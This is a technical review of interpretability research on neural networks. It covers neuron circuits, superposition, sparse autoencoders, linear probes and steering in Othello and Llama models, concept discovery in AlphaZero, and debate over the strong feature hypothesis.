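In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an ordinary network, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They did not modify the model, so their method did not reduce its performance. The main task was to make a verb agree with its subject, for example by continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is". The team estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the right choice, kept the highest-ranked neurons and set the rest to their average activations. A single layer has more than 14,000 neurons, but keeping about 200 preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing those 200 almost eliminated it.

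Circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders were no smaller than those built from neurons. This weakens one of the main reasons for using these autoencoders, which must be trained separately and reproduce a model's activations only approximately. Earlier comparisons had favoured them partly because researchers measured each MLP layer after its final matrix had mixed the neurons. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing, the neuron circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. That fits the argument about axes, since the operation that acts on each unit separately comes just before the mixing. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap between the neuron and autoencoder circuits.

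The team also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 whose machine-written descriptions seemed meaningful into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, but changing a group labelled "state" did not alter the model's top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state.

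A few neurons can thus control a behaviour in a large model, much as certain channels carry the plan in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. But the neurons in a small circuit may each have several meanings, because the test identifies only which neurons matter for one task, not what else they do. In the Dallas circuit, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

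## Features as directions: the theory of 2022 and its evidence

If a network stores its features along directions that span many neurons, that would help explain why a single neuron can have several unrelated meanings. The idea that directions carry meaning grew out of work on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier language programs used to represent words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The difference between the vectors for a male word and its female counterpart seemed to be roughly the same for every such pair.

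The example became famous, but the arithmetic often fails. Lee and colleagues describe tests of a set of word vectors called GloVe on questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" GloVe's answer was the word whose vector pointed in the direction closest to the result of the arithmetic. It got 75% right on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger set called BATS. Word vectors seem to have a direction for some relations between words but not for many others.

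Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this kind of structure is nonetheless widespread in neural networks. On their account, activations are sums of feature vectors. A language model presumably has to represent far more than 500 things, but a layer with 500 units has only 500 perpendicular directions. If the directions only have to be *nearly* perpendicular, the number that fit can grow exponentially with the number of units. Representing features this way is called superposition, and it makes the features interfere with one another.

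### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features, each either absent (0) or present (1). It can give them vectors at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0), and measuring it along the three vectors gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two readings should be 0, and their error is called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, corrects the readings to 1, 0 and 0.

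If the first two features are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU corrects the third reading to 0, but the other two stay at half strength. If all three features are present, their vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

The alternative is to give two features a unit each and ignore the third. The better option depends on how *sparse* the features are, meaning how rarely each one is present. The table gives the average squared error, summed over the three features, assuming they occur independently.

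| Each feature is present in | Two stored, one ignored | Three stored, no ReLU | Three stored, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 inputs | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 20 inputs | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

Ignoring a feature causes an error every time it appears. With the ReLU, storing all three features causes an error only when at least two appear together. If each appears in 1 in 20 inputs, that happens in fewer than 1 in 100. Without the ReLU, the features interfere whenever any one of them is present, so the extra feature isn't worth storing, however rare it is.

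Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would learn such arrangements. Each network compressed a list of made-up features into a shorter list of numbers, then estimated the original list using the same weights, an added constant and a ReLU. Training reduced the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Networks without the ReLU stored only as many features as there were numbers in the shorter list. Networks with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always present, but stored more features when each was present less often.

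With five features and two units, which features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so one feature adds about 0.31 to its neighbour's reading, and a ReLU doesn't remove this error because it is positive. To correct for it, the network learned a negative constant, which pushes small readings below zero, and slightly longer vectors, which make up for what the constant subtracts.

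The changes between arrangements were abrupt. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features mostly sorted themselves into small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, with little or no interference between groups. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their set-up, and said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Real features differ in importance and often occur together, and a real network has to compute with its features as well as store them. But the experiments establish that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that sparsity makes it worthwhile.

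### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues worked out how many units, *d*, a layer needs to represent *m* possible features when at most *k* of them are present in any one text. The number depends on how the features are read out.

- If any method of reading is allowed, a number of units on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. This follows from older results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.
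- If each feature has to be readable with a weighted sum, to within a fixed error, on the order of *k*² log *m* units is enough, and at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) is necessary.

In the three-feature example, the activation (0.5, 0.87) fits the strengths (1, 1, 0), but it also fits (2, 2, 1), because equal amounts of the three vectors cancel. A decoding method that requires non-negative strengths and chooses the fit with the smallest total recovers (1, 1, 0) exactly, whereas a weighted sum along each vector gave only half the right strength.

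The *k*² arises because the reading for one feature picks up a little interference from each of the other features present. Keeping the total interference below ε requires every pair of directions to overlap by less than about ε/*k*. Random directions meet this limit once the number of units reaches roughly log *m* divided by the square of the permitted overlap, or *k*² log *m*/ε². Doubling the number of features present at once therefore roughly quadruples the units needed. Squaring the total number of possible features only doubles them, so a layer can store a very large number of features as long as each text uses few of them.

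Garg and colleagues also found that adding a constant and a ReLU to the reader does not greatly increase the number of features, although the ReLU did so in the toy networks. The two studies count errors differently. Garg's team allows a small error in every reading, whereas the toy networks are trained on the sum of squared errors over all features, so many small errors can outweigh the benefit of storing one more feature.

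A feature's storage and reading directions can also be very different, as the first section mentioned, and a simple construction shows this. Suppose each feature has its own vector *c* of length 1, perpendicular to those of the other features, and that *p* and *q* are two more vectors of length 1, perpendicular to each other and to every *c*. Each feature is stored along *c* + 3*p* and read along *c* + 3*q*. Because *p* and *q* contribute nothing to the dot product, each reading gives its own feature a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0. A feature's storage and reading directions are about 84 degrees apart, while the storage directions of any two features are only about 26 degrees apart. Features with similar storage directions can therefore be perfectly readable. Interference is small when each storage vector is nearly perpendicular to the *reading* vectors of the other features.

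### Finding the directions with sparse autoencoders

These results show that a layer could hold many features, but not which ones it holds. *Toy Models of Superposition* used features that its researchers had made up and therefore already knew, but in a real network researchers have to find the features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats this as a known problem called sparse dictionary learning: find a set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder tackles it with a middle layer that is usually much wider than the layer under study. For an activation *h*, an encoder computes a list of strengths, *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), with one strength for each entry in the dictionary. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as *h*′ = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d, where each column of *W*_d is the direction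 for one entry. Training adjusts all these weights over a large collection of activations to minimise

‖*h* − *h*′‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, which favours explanations with few entries. In the three-feature example, (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) reconstruct the activation equally well, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger value gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. For a single feature of strength 1 with a direction of length 1, the loss (1 − *f*)² + λ*f* is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2.

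The method needs no labels, and researchers work out what an entry means afterwards, mainly from the texts that activate it most. An autoencoder gives two vectors for each feature, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, and there has been some confusion over which is the feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues' distinction suggests there need not be just one, since the encoder vector reads the feature and the decoder vector writes it.

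*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an autoencoder to decompose the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, and activating it made the model produce Arabic text. Autoencoders trained on different models found mostly similar features, and these were more similar across models than they were to the neurons of their own model. This is some evidence that the features reflect something real about language.

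The team also varied the size of the dictionary from 512 entries to over 131,000, and found that features split as it grew. A single feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, became three narrower ones. The number of features therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, which later became one of the objections to the idea of a complete catalogue.

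Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token (a word or part of a word). Some entries were "dead", meaning they never activated in 10 million tokens, and larger dictionaries had a larger share of dead entries.

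Its best-known entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence for this label. The entry activates for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the entry's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. However, the label fits the weaker activations less well. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the entry is active.

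Superposition also complicates the next step, explaining how features affect one another. In the three-feature example, a unit that reads the first feature also receives −0.5 from each of the others, only because the vectors overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such accidental connections as a central problem in moving from explaining one output to explaining the whole network.

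### The Othello network

Nobody has a list of a language model's real features to compare with a dictionary. A board game is a better test in this respect because the position on the board is known. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a move flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves to predict which moves would be legal next. The transformer never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet probes with a hidden layer accurately recovered the position from its activations. Linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against linear features.

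Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each square as belonging to the player about to move, to the opponent, or to nobody, rather than as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got right.

| Probe | Earliest layer probed | Midway | Best layer |
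|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Always guessing the most likely colour for each square at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, so the linear probe for colour started out barely better than guessing. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently reports up to 99.5% accuracy for "mine" and "yours", and finds that a linear probe succeeds even in a one-layer network.

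The labels matter because a linear probe can succeed with one set and fail with another. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and another is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign, so its colour depends on their product. A linear probe can't compute that product because it only takes weighted sums, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

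The team was right to suspect the labels, but their success also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. When a linear probe fails, a defender of the hypothesis can always reply that it tested for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should name the model, layer, feature and data, so that a failure counts against a specific claim.

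Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 test cases, they picked a square and added the vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer to change who owned it. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than the 0.12 of an earlier and more complicated editing method. Adding the vector for "empty" to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Few steering results are as convincing, because the rules of Othello determine the right answer in every case.

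Linear features also let researchers trace where information came from. Since the residual stream is a sum of contributions from each part of the network, they can compare each contribution with a feature's direction. The information that the first attention layer added about moves already played pointed nearly opposite to the "empty" directions, which mark squares where nobody has played. The average cosine was −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite.

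The network's representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may suffice when few empty squares are left. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, with only 0.11 errors per case, so the network seems to combine several methods.

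### Steering vectors in language models

Steering a language model is much less reliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested a common method on 36 behaviours and personality traits in Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each question had two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour being tested. Braun ran the model on 250 questions with each answer attached and recorded the activations. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun then added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how far its preference moved towards the answers that showed the behaviour.

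On average, the vector moved the preference in the right direction, but for about a third of the questions it moved it in the wrong one. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

The best explanation Braun found was disagreement among the examples. Each question gives a difference between the two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two questions give (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), which is close to both. If they give (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1), which is short and close to neither. For the behaviours easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and for the hardest they were more than four times as long. Steering also worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering vector.

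Changing the prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven ways of producing the activations, such as adding instructions or worked examples, but none was consistently better than the others. The resulting vectors sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Yet behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with all of them. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents these behaviours.

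That is plausible, but the evidence is a set of correlations in one fairly old model answering two-choice questions. Low agreement between examples might also mean that a dataset groups several behaviours under one name, each of which could have its own direction. Braun found that linear classifiers could separate the two sets of activations even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence, because the classifiers were trained on the same 1,000 activations that Braun then used to measure the separation. A linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

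A steering vector that works may still have side effects. Braun cites earlier research in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. This can happen whenever the directions for two features aren't perpendicular.

### Why features might be linear

The evidence that at least some features are directions is strong enough to need an explanation. Elhage and colleagues point out that most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums. A unit that computes a weighted sum responds more strongly the better its input matches a pattern. If the result lies along a direction, any unit in the next layer can pick it up with another weighted sum. A feature stored in a more complicated way would take additional layers to decode, so they think networks can use such representations but that these will generally be inefficient. Because the argument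 is about efficiency, it allows exceptions, such as the circular features that researchers later found for days of the week.

A more precise argument starts from how a language model produces its output. Its last step gives each word *y* a score, *h*·*u*_y, where *h* is the final activation and *u*_y is a vector belonging to that word. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by making each probability proportional to e raised to the score. The ratio of two probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between the scores:

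log [P("king") / P("queen")] = *h*·(*u*_king − *u*_queen).

The architecture guarantees a direction in the last layer along which a weighted sum gives the model's preference for "king" over "queen". Building on this in 2024, Kiho Park's team gave conditions under which a concept such as gender has one direction across many pairs of words, and Yibo Jiang's team argued that softmax and the usual training objective encourage such structure.

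As Lee and colleagues point out, these theorems apply only to the last layer. The activations of earlier layers pass through further non-linear operations before they affect the output, so the equation above does not hold for them. But experiments find the clearest linear features in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The non-linear features that Lee and colleagues collected as counterexamples come most often from the last layer, and nobody has yet explained this mismatch between the theorems and the experiments.

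Training data may matter as well as architecture. In 2025 Jack Merullo and others studied when a fixed matrix and constant can turn a model's activation for a subject, such as France, into its representation of a related object, such as Paris. This is a broader kind of linearity than having a single direction. It tended to appear when the subject and object often occurred together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do, but not for rarer pairs such as companies and their chief executives, even though earlier work had found that models learned both relations well. Lee and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and that frequency may not be the cause or the only factor. If it is a cause, experiments on familiar facts will make linear features look more common than they are.

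## What researchers found inside AlphaZero's network, 2021 to 2025

Chess is a harder test than Othello because players describe positions using concepts such as king safety, as well as where the pieces are. McGrath and colleagues, whose probes of AlphaZero were an example in the first section, ran the first large test of whether a chess network represents such concepts. Earlier researchers had found recognisable features mostly in networks trained on human writing or human labels, so the features might have come from that data. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so any human concepts in its activations must have come from playing chess.

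### Human concepts without human games

The team defined a concept as any function that gives each position a number. They wrote 116 of these themselves, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. They took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written formula that scores a position on factors such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. The positions came from 100,000 human games picked at random, and the team held back 30,000 positions to score each probe.

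AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board. The team fitted a separate probe for each concept at each block and at many points in the million-step training run. The resulting grid of scores for each concept shows where in the network and when in training the concept becomes readable. The fitting penalised large weights, so each probe relied on only a small fraction of the 16,384 numbers.

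For a yes-or-no concept, a probe scores 0 if it is right half the time and 1 if it is always right, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8. For other concepts, the score is r², which compares the probe's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 4 and the probe gives 1, then r² is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

After 64,000 training steps, the probe for Stockfish's total score did better than 0.75 from the tenth block onwards, although nobody had trained the network to imitate Stockfish. Many other concepts were similarly barely readable before about 32,000 steps, after which their scores rose steeply through the early blocks and levelled off around the tenth. The network learned the standard opening moves in roughly the same period of training.

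Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero saved at different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of what the pieces are worth, the version from 32,000 had a solid one, and the version from 64,000 differed mainly in its understanding of king safety. The team found a similar order when they used the concepts to predict the network's value output, with material mattering early and king safety and mobility becoming important later. This links the concepts to the network's judgements, though only by correlation.

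A second training run gave similar concept scores, but different runs could prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. Experts consider that reply and its main rival about equally good, so neither preference was a mistake. Still, knowing which concepts a network represents may not be enough to predict its move.

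### Concepts that fade, and errors with a pattern

Some concepts became easier to predict from the network's activations, then harder again. In a well-trained network, Stockfish's "threats" term was most predictable from an early block, and its predictability dropped sharply in the blocks after that. It also became less predictable late in training, as AlphaZero became stronger. Stockfish's material score became less predictable from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps.

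McGrath and colleagues suggest several explanations for the falling score. Later blocks may discard information that earlier ones have already used, or store it in a form that no weighted sum can read. AlphaZero may also value threats differently from Stockfish, whose threats term depends on both which threats exist and how much each is worth. The network evidently represents some threats, since probes predicted with high accuracy whether a player could capture the opposing queen. But the falling score can't show which explanation is right, and only storage in a form that no weighted sum can read would count against the strong linear representation hypothesis.

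A low score can also result from the probe's limits. For example, one of the 256 numbers for each square might be positive whenever an enemy queen on that square can be captured. A probe needs a weight for all 64 squares to detect every case, but it is penalised for each weight it uses. It may therefore keep only the weights for squares where queens are most often in danger, and miss other cases that the network does represent. Concepts involving pawns were over-represented among the failures, perhaps because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

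The team also looked for a pattern in the worst errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score at the tenth block, examining the 0.05% of test positions where it was furthest off. In 12 of these positions the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, usually partway through an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such a capture because Stockfish's search follows an exchange to the end before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to take the coming capture into account. This was the first combination of concept, block and training stage the team tried, so they had not picked it for being a striking example.

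These errors suggest that the network looks at least one move ahead. Results from another probe also suggest this. The probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and it became more accurate through successive blocks. Researchers later found representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

McGrath's team acknowledged that their probes measure correlation, and explained why intervening would be difficult. If a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook, moving the queen off the line removes the threat to capture it but also puts the king in check, so researchers cannot change the first concept without changing the second. Editing the activations directly avoids this, but might put the network into a state that no real position produces.

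The team studied only the network, which they described as the "intuitive" side of chess, and left the calculation for later work. This remains the main limit on what their findings can explain about search. Finding king safety in an activation may help explain AlphaZero's first guess at a move, but not why the search kept or rejected it.

### Concept vectors from the search tree

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), including several of McGrath's co-authors, looked for concepts that human players did not already have. Probes could not find these because they need labels, so the team used the search's preferences instead.

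They started from a position and ran the search, then compared the line of moves it favoured with a line it had rejected. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the network's activation for the position at step *t* of the favoured line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activation at the same step of the rejected line. The method looks for the vector *v* with the smallest total weight, |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + |*v*₃| + …, such that

*v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

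Suppose a layer has three units and each line has two steps. The favoured line gives (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 2, 1), while the rejected line gives (1, 1, 3) and then (2, 3, 1). In the favoured line, the first unit is higher by 2 at both steps, and the other two are never higher. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) puts the favoured line ahead by 1 at each step, and no vector with a smaller total weight can do that. Under the published formula, a vector of zeros satisfies every condition and has the smallest possible weight, so a working version must rule it out somehow. This example does so by requiring a lead of at least 1.

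The real lines were up to ten moves deep. The team required a clear gap in estimated value or visit counts, to avoid comparing lines that the search rated about equally. They also used several rejected lines that branched off from the favoured one at different points. For concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

As with the linear classifiers in Braun's steering experiments, success on the examples used for fitting means little. One position's search supplies at most a few dozen conditions, while *v* has 16,384 adjustable entries at the main layer studied, so some *v* will almost always meet the conditions, regardless of why the search preferred its move. The vector is evidence for a concept only if it also works on other positions.

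The method did generalise when the team tried it on known concepts. In an earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), 99% of the conditions for the presence of particular pieces still held in new examples at the main layer. The share was 92% for strategic themes from a collection of chess puzzles and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Ten examples were often enough for the pieces.

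### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

To find new concepts, the team used positions where the final network and a somewhat weaker version preferred different moves, all taken from AlphaZero's own games. They then applied two filters to the resulting vectors.

The first test was whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, the team collected *prototypes*, other positions where the favoured line also scores higher along *v* than a rejected one. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. In the examples they show, students learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

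The student receives only positions and the final network's move probabilities, not *v* itself. The student's success is evidence that *v* picks out positions with something useful in common, but not that the final network uses *v* to choose its moves.

The second filter was for novelty. The team recorded activations for 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and human games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones, no matter how many directions the team used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors would pass both filters.

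The novelty filter shows only that a vector fits the network's activations for AlphaZero's games better than those for human games. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so a human player may still know an idea that the filter labels "novel". Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any new chess concept is likely to resemble familiar ones, and that their method does not describe concepts in words that could be compared.

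### Teaching four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the final test. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

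| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. By the usual formula, 8 gains and 2 losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is much less certain than reported.

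The team call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants. They also say that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the training may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They think priming is less likely with players of this standard, who look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to show whether priming had an effect.

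It can be hard to say what a concept consists of. In one puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop on a square where a pawn can drive it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later and still stands better, but would be losing if the pawn had stayed where it was. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the training and two of four afterwards, but Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common.

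### Does the vector explain the choice?

Schut and colleagues assumed that the network represents concepts linearly. They call this a strong assumption and accept that their method may miss concepts stored in other ways. McGrath's team also used linear probes. Both studies show that many chess concepts are linearly readable, which supports the weak linear representation hypothesis. They provide little evidence about the strong one, because a method that looks only for directions cannot show that there is nothing else to find.

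The second assumption is that the search favours a line because of a concept. But Schut and colleagues say the mathematical reason is that each move in the favoured line has the highest estimated value. They add that many conceptual explanations might fit the same choice, and that a plan may involve several concepts even though the method looks for one. The favoured line also usually leads to positions that AlphaZero rates more highly, so a vector that only tracks who is winning could satisfy the conditions. The filters make this less likely, but they don't test why the search made its choice.

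Schut and colleagues did intervene on the network in the 2023 version, by adding concept vectors to its activations while it solved puzzles on strategic themes. The network found the right move more often, and the improvement was greatest with the vectors that had generalised best. This is good evidence that those vectors influence the network, but they came from themes that people had already labelled, and the test measured the network's policy without any search. To show that a discovered vector explains a choice made by the search, researchers would need to remove it from the activations for every position the search visits and check whether the search still favours the same line.

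### A sparse autoencoder for pairs of lines

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to find many such concepts at once in Leela. Each input to the autoencoder joins the activation for the current position to the activation for a later position from either a good line or a worse one. The dictionary has two parts, one for features that the two lines share and another for features that distinguish them. For each shared feature, training adds the penalty |*c*⁺ − *c*⁻|, where *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ are the feature's strengths in the good and worse lines. This penalty is zero when the feature is equally strong in both. For a distinguishing feature with strengths *d*⁺ and *d*⁻, the penalty is |*d*⁺ × *d*⁻|, which is zero when the feature is absent from at least one line.

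The features separated good lines from bad ones only slightly better than chance. Poupart trained a linear classifier to tell them apart and measured its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The classifier scored 0.566 with the distinguishing features, 0.537 with the shared ones and 0.578 with both. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if good and bad lines were equally common. A few hand-picked features seemed to have a chess meaning, such as a threat by a rook, but others responded to a single square or one particular line of play.

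The lines were also a poor guide to what a search would choose, because Poupart generated them from the network's raw outputs, without the visit counts that a tree search builds up. Even a clear separation would have been evidence about the network alone, not about the search.

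## The strong feature hypothesis named and disputed, 2024

The researchers who searched AlphaZero for new chess concepts assumed that its network represents concepts linearly, and they admitted that this was a strong assumption. In August 2024 Lewis Smith argued in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that much interpretability research relies on an even stronger, unstated assumption. Smith worked on interpretability, including sparse autoencoders, at Google DeepMind, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

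### Four separate claims

Smith distinguished two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The *weak* linear representation hypothesis is that they represent some or many of their features this way, and the *strong* one is that they represent all or the vast majority this way. He thought there was considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis, but that finding many linear features does little to show there are no nonlinear ones.

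The third claim is superposition, and the fourth is *monosemanticity*, the claim that each direction represents something a person can understand in isolation. Researchers openly discussed linearity and superposition, but Smith thought they often took monosemanticity for granted. For example, they judged dictionaries by how easily a person could label each entry from the texts that activate it.

The strong linear representation hypothesis and monosemanticity are logically independent, so there are four possibilities:

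| | People can understand every variable | People cannot understand some variables |
|---|---|---|
| **All features are directions** | A full list of directions would describe the network in readable terms | The list would be complete, but some entries would be obscure |
| **Some features are not directions** | Everything is readable, but a search for directions would miss part of it | The list would be incomplete and partly obscure |

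Superposition is compatible with all four, because it concerns only how many directions fit into a layer. Smith's "strong feature hypothesis" is the top left cell. Proposals to check a model's safety by listing its features depend on this hypothesis.

Smith also questioned a common reason for expecting ever larger catalogues of features. Anthropic's team had speculated that Claude 3 Sonnet might have orders of magnitude more features than their dictionary of 34 million entries. He thought a main motive for such estimates was that models can state facts for which nobody has found a feature. But this implies missing features only if a network needs a direction for everything it knows, as the strong hypothesis claims. The network could instead hold the knowledge tacitly, in Dennett's sense, without a dedicated direction for each fact.

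### Objections to a catalogue

A catalogue of simple concepts requires a way to decide which concepts are simple. Smith asked whether "dog" is simple or a compound of the breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, a network might represent it with a separate direction or as a variation on "dog". He accepted that a direction can have a clearer meaning than a neuron, but doubted that the world is already divided into basic concepts for a network to find.

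Even where there is a natural set of features, a large dictionary may not find it. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. Smith noted that a dictionary with enough entries might learn all nine combinations instead of the six directions. This can happen because sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the entries' strengths. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1, the activation for a blue square is their sum, which has length 1.41. Separate "blue" and "square" entries reconstruct it with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" entry of length 1 reconstructs it with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ.

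The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten attributes with ten values each need 100 directions but have ten billion combinations. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every activation in its training data, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them. Smith compared this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man who gives each number its own name, such as "the Whale", and cannot see why this is the opposite of a number system.

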